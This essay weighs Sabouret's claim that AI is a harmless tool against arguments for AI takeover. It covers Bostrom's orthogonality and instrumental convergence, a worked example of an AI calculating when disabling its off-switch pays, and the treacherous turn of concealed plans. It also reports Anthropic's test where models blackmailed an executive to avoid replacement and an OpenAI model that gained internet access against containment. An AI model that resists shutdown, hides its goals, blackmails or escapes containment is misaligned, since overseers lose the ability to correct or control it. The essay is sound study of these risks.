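Sabouret's car will never design a faster car, but the statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity, and designing machines is one of those activities. Good called the resulting series of improvements an "intelligence explosion" and thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to control it.

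Bostrom developed the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He wrote that the rate at which a system's intelligence *I* improves equals the "optimization power" *O* applied to improving it, divided by its "recalcitrance" *R*, which is how hard further improvement is:

d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*

At first *O* comes from human engineers. Once the system does most of the work of improving itself, *O* grows with *I*. If *O* is proportional to *I* while *R* stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If *R* also grows in proportion to *I*, because each improvement makes the next one harder, the two effects cancel and intelligence grows linearly. The argument therefore depends on how fast the difficulty rises, which nobody can determine by reasoning alone. Bostrom thought a rapid explosion likely enough to worry about, because it could leave people no time to correct a mistake and give one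 project a decisive lead over all others.

This is a serious problem for Sabouret's second premise even in its original form. To get started, the process needs only programs that are very good at AI research. They don't have to be able to make sandwiches or be general in any other sense, and Sabouret accepts that specialised programs can outperform people.

The first evidence of such a feedback loop is now available, though it is hard to interpret. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR concluded that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration, and found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But METR's *Independent Assessment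 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning properly.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. If AI research depends heavily on judgment about which questions to pursue, that judgment could become the bottleneck. A single doubling of speed is compatible with either of Bostrom's scenarios, because it does not show whether the next doubling will be easier or harder.

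## Can a tool without a will be dangerous?

Sabouret's third premise is that a machine is a tool without a will, so any danger comes from the people who use it. If this is true, it should also hold for superhuman AI, so he needs this premise most if his second one fails.

### What Sabouret does fear

In his interview with Altissia, Sabouret described an algorithm that makes decisions from medical images. A hospital could use it to give a doctor a recommendation, or to trigger an operation automatically, "even without the patient's consent". He called the automatic operation alienating and the recommendation intelligent, because a recommendation allows for the technology's limits and the importance of the doctor's role. The algorithm is the same in both cases, so he concluded that we should fear and prevent the misuse of AI but not AI itself.

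Sabouret uses "misuse" to mean more than crime, and it could include a hospital automating its operations with excellent intentions. His book with Bibard discusses similar problems. According to Mermet, it begins with companies that cut costs by replacing their advisers with software that handles only standard cases. Bibard and Sabouret object to removing every human from a decision, because people can solve new problems and stop decisions that are stupid or even dangerous. They illustrate this with a dispute between Charles Perrow, a sociologist who thought accidents were inevitable in some complex systems, and Karl Weick, an organisational theorist who put more trust in attentive people.

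The two authors also think it makes no sense to hold an AI responsible for anything. This is sensible, since a company should not be able to blame its software. But we can know who would be responsible for a disaster without knowing how likely it is. People living downstream of a badly built dam are right to fear it, even though the dam has no will and its engineers are to blame if it bursts.

Sabouret compares AI with nuclear physics, where he would regulate the misuse and not the science. This comparison has the same difficulty. The operators at Chernobyl in 1986 were carrying out a safety test on a reactor whose design made it unstable at low power. They made serious mistakes, but none of them wanted an explosion. Regulators therefore inspect the design of reactors as well as how people use them.

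His worry that excessive use of deep learning will damage ecosystems is another example. The damage is an unintended side effect of using resources for something else, and the main argument that AI could take over is also about side effects.

### The argument for takeover

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) begins by warning against attributing human motives to machines, as people do when they say that a car "didn't want to start". Sabouret would endorse this warning. Bostrom thinks an AI could be far less like us than an alien would be, because an alien would have evolved. Sabouret takes the difference between people and machines as a reason not to expect a plan to enslave us, but Bostrom points out that it is equally a reason not to expect kindness from machines.

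His argument, which he developed in *Superintelligence* two years later, has three main premises:

1. **Orthogonality thesis:** almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal.
2. **Instrumental convergence:** agents with very different final goals would have reason to seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation.
3. **Decisive advantage:** the first superintelligence might become powerful enough to shape the future as its goals require, whatever anyone else did.

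If its final goal also differed from what people want, it could take over. A misspecified objective, like the one in the boat race, can create that difference.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He allows that there may be moral truths that any fully rational being would obey, but a system could plan superbly without grasping them. The orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible, and Bostrom says it might be possible to build a superintelligence that values human welfare. But the thesis means we can't count on a sufficiently intelligent machine to correct a bad goal by itself.

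For the second premise, Bostrom lists five things that would help with almost any goal: survival, keeping the goal unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. He dislikes calling these "drives", because the word suggests an inner urge. He points out that most people fill out their tax returns to avoid trouble that would get in the way of other things they want, and nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

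The third premise is the most speculative. In *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, Betz (2017) reconstructs the book's argument with a very strong version of this premise, in which the system would have the means to bring any resource on Earth, including people, under its control. Bostrom (2012) is more careful, noting that the reasons for acquiring resources become much more complicated if the system faces rivals of similar power, and that expansion may not be worthwhile without advanced technology.

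### A program that calculates pi

One of Bostrom's examples is a superintelligence whose only final goal is to calculate the digits of pi. Suppose its operators have a 10% chance of switching it off each year. If it cooperates with them, it will run for about ten years on average. Alternatively, it could try to disable the switch. Let *q* be its chance of success, and suppose that success would let it run for 1,000 years, while failure would make the operators switch it off at once. (The numbers are invented for illustration.) The expected running times are:

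- Cooperating: 1/0.1 = 10 years
- Disabling the switch: 1,000 × *q* years

Disabling the switch therefore produces more digits whenever *q* is greater than 1%. The system doesn't have to hate people, fear death or be conscious to make this calculation. Nobody had to give it a survival instinct either, since it needs to keep running to calculate digits. It would also calculate faster with more computers and electricity, including those that people are using, though it would have no use for people as slaves or cattle.

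The system can start without a secret plan. While it is weak and *q* is below 1%, the same goal makes cooperation the better choice, so engineers who tested it would see good behaviour and might find no plot. Bostrom calls the later change a "treacherous turn". *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from his 2014 book, gives the example of an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it is helpful and earns money. Once it is intelligent enough, it works out that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal better. It might then hide this idea until nobody could stop it. In Bostrom's argument, secrecy is a possible result of having the wrong goal.

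Bostrom's argument for self-preservation could fail if the system's goal does not extend into the future. If the goal in this example covered only the digits calculated today, running for another thousand years would not help the system achieve it. Even a modest goal could still cause trouble, though. Bostrom imagines a system told to make just 32 paperclips, which then acquires more and more resources to check that it has made 32. But he adds that the system would do this only if nothing in its goal counted against the extra checking, so a penalty for using resources might prevent it.

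In *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk*, VanRullen (2025) concludes that the risk depends mainly on what an AI system can do and very little on whether it feels anything. The paper quotes a thought experiment by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, in which you analyse a program and conclude that running it will destroy humanity. If someone then tells you that the program will also be conscious, you have no reason to change your prediction. VanRullen thought in 2025 that AI was still relatively far from human level.

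### What it means for a machine to want something

Bostrom's examples assume that the system has a goal. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares try to explain how it would get one. In an online supplement, *Learning to Want*, they say an AI "wants" something if it reliably steers the world towards certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting to changes, whether or not it has anything like human feelings.

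According to Lawfare's review of the book, they give the example of the chess program Stockfish, which they describe as "wanting" to win because it defends its pieces, lays traps and takes advantage of openings. Any successful chess program will protect its queen because that helps it win. They think the same is true of training in general: "if [a mind] is being trained to succeed ...". They also expect companies to find it very hard to control which goals result.

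Soares told Clearer Thinking that if very powerful systems do not care about us and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". *But why would the AI kill us*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that a superintelligence could have a motive to kill us without hating us, because people who have built one superintelligence could build a second, which might compete with the first.

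In *Computers Don't Want*, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2025) rejects all this for reasons very close to Sabouret's. He thinks of computing as a Turing machine, which has no desires and only follows its instructions. He agrees that such machines can be impossibly hard to understand, but says we should not mistake our lack of understanding for evidence of agency. If an AI seems to pursue goals, he writes, that is "a property of its training". He worries more about malicious misuse and misplaced trust, and accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of substituting "metaphor for mechanism".

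Fortnow is right that saying an AI "wants" something can imply too much. But Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires only a property of the AI's training. Stockfish's skill at chess comes entirely from its programming and training, yet it will beat anyone who plays against it, whether or not it "really" wants to win.

A better objection is that Stockfish protects its queen but does nothing to avoid being unplugged, because it plans only moves on the chessboard. To behave like the pi calculator, a system would need to take its own situation into account and pursue an aim that lasts beyond the current task. Training a system to succeed at many separate tasks might produce such an aim, or it might produce a collection of habits that each work well enough. Companies are nevertheless moving in the riskier direction by building agents that work for days. Such agents have to notice obstacles and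 get around them, and these obstacles include being switched off.

For this reason, the argument supports concern much better than it supports the book's title. In *Humble Superintelligence*, Schwitzgebel (2026) agrees that building superintelligence would carry a significant chance of human extinction, but does not share the book's near-certainty. One of his reasons is that people might design a humble, cautious superintelligence. The orthogonality thesis is compatible with this, since it allows for good goals as well as bad ones.

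### Machines did not evolve

The best-known defence of a view like Sabouret's is Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun. They argue that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in our evolution as primates. Natural selection gave animals a survival instinct, but AI systems did not go through natural selection, so they had no need to evolve one, and their intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it". Even among animals, Zador and LeCun say, seeking dominance seems to have more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. Female Asian elephants, for example, are highly intelligent and live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies.

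This is a good answer to people who think machines will naturally become power-hungry as they become more intelligent, but Bostrom isn't one of them. Zador and LeCun's claim that intelligence supplies the means and not the goal is close to the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom had also explained, seven years earlier, why a system that places no value on its own survival could still have reason to protect itself.

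Russell replied in an online discussion soon after the article appeared. He described a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee, in a world where a person might switch it off. If the robot can disable that person first, doing so is part of the best plan for fetching coffee. LeCun answered that the robot's reason to protect itself disappears once it has delivered the coffee, and that it would be extremely stupid to give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards.

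LeCun's answer is more useful than the point about evolution because it identifies what would have to go right. Russell's robot is dangerous only because its designers included nothing but coffee in its goal. Whether engineers can write or train in adequate safeguards depends on their skill, and they have misspecified objectives before, so their success shouldn't be taken for granted. Zador and LeCun end their article by saying that even in the worst case the robots "will remain under our command", but their point about evolution doesn't show this.

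### Corporations as machines

The neuroscientist Romain Brette, in *On the existential risks of artificial intelligence*, accepts that a system without any intentions might harm us while optimising some criterion, and he does not try to show that an AI takeover is impossible. But he says people have already built powerful entities of this kind, namely large corporations, which he calls "profit robots". They are designed to maximise profit, and they treat the law as one more cost. His main example is Volkswagen, which programmed its engines to hide their real emissions during official tests. He considers fear of evil AI "an anthropomorphic distraction" from dangers like this, and thinks the reasonable worry is that AI will make corporations more powerful still.

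Brette's comparison is good, but it undermines the tool argument. If a corporation can do great harm without wanting anything in the human sense, then the lack of a will does not make a machine safe. A corporation also has weaknesses that a superintelligence might lack. It consists of people, who can refuse orders, talk to journalists or go to prison, as some Volkswagen managers did. It also works at human speed. Outside researchers found that Volkswagen's cars polluted much more on the road than in the laboratory, and governments could punish the company.

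Whether the fear of AI takeover is a distraction depends partly on how likely a takeover is and how bad it would be. Price (2023) proposes in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it. Brette is right that takeover is hypothetical, but he gives no reason to think it improbable enough to ignore under this rule. But the rule does not tell us how to divide our attention between takeover and the harm corporations already do, so Brette can still fairly argue about that.

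Sabouret told Mermet he was particularly interested in Bibard's idea that some catastrophes are inevitable but that human adaptability will let us recover from them. Price's rule also bears on this idea. We probably would recover from most catastrophes, but a takeover would be different, because the people who were supposed to put things right would no longer be in control.

### Blackmail in a simulated office

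In June 2025 Anthropic published an experiment on 16 models from several developers, each acting as an email assistant at a fictional company. In the best-known version, the model read that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of trials, and GPT-4.1 in 80%. The researchers had not told the models to blackmail anyone. In the main version they had given the models a goal that conflicted with the company's new plans, but the threat of replacement alone was sometimes enough to lead to blackmail.

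The situation was highly artificial, because the researchers put the incriminating email in front of the model and closed off most of the harmless ways to avoid replacement. Anthropic said it had seen no such behaviour in real use. The rates are therefore very weak evidence of how often an ordinary AI office assistant would blackmail someone.

The experiment also cannot show that the models had a lasting goal of surviving. Language models learn from huge numbers of stories, and a doomed assistant that happens to discover an affair is an obvious set-up for a blackmail plot, so a model might just have continued the story. But if a model can send real emails, an executive who receives its threat is no safer even if this explanation is right. The experiment does show that models can choose a harmful means that nobody suggested to them, which is a small part of what instrumental convergence predicts.

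### A pause at OpenAI

In a more recent case, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 after a research model gained limited internet access. The company gave its account in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, and now trains its frontier models without live internet access.

The incident is evidence that a leading developer's containment can fail, but it is much weaker evidence about the model's goals. A model might go online because it has a long-term aim that requires internet access, or because the internet offers a quick way to finish its current task. Gaining access is consistent with either explanation.

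Sabouret could fairly point out that people noticed the problem, stopped the work and fixed it, as one would hope with any tool. But his distinction between a neutral tool and its misuse does not fit the case well, because the model was still under research and the problem did not depend on a malicious user. Responsibility certainly lay with people, in this case the developer.

### Do the two fears compete?

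Critics often argue that talk of takeover distracts from more urgent problems. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that extinction by a rogue superintelligence is unlikely, though not impossible, and that people should preferably debate "real challenges". It also accepts that misuse of much weaker AI could cause massive numbers of deaths. Attention and money are limited, so concerns about takeover and more urgent problems do compete to some extent.

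Many of the safeguards are the same, however. Sabouret wants a doctor to decide whether to operate. Requiring a person's approval before any irreversible action would protect patients from careless hospitals and also limit what a system with the wrong goal could do. Tests for dangerous abilities would help against both misuse and bad goals. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio lists hacking, manipulation and strategic reasoning among the skills that would make an AI with bad goals dangerous, and the same skills would make an AI useful to a criminal. Strong security at AI companies makes it harder for thieves to steal a model and for the model to escape.

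Human approval is a limited safeguard. A doctor who approves every recommendation without reading it adds little protection, and a system that is good at persuasion could get bad plans approved. Addressing the fear of takeover also requires a way to check what goals a system is pursuing when its good behaviour might be temporary. Sabouret's proposals for preventing misuse, such as better public education about AI, do not provide this.

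The two fears can also favour opposite policies. Someone who shares Brette's distrust of corporations might want companies to publish their models to spread power more widely, but nobody can withdraw a published model that turns out to be dangerous. A perfectly obedient AI would solve the problem of takeover, but it would also be ideal for a dictator.

Sabouret disagrees most sharply with Yudkowsky and Soares about when to intervene. He would regulate what people do with AI but not the science itself. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, because they think it would be too late to wait until there was a use to regulate.
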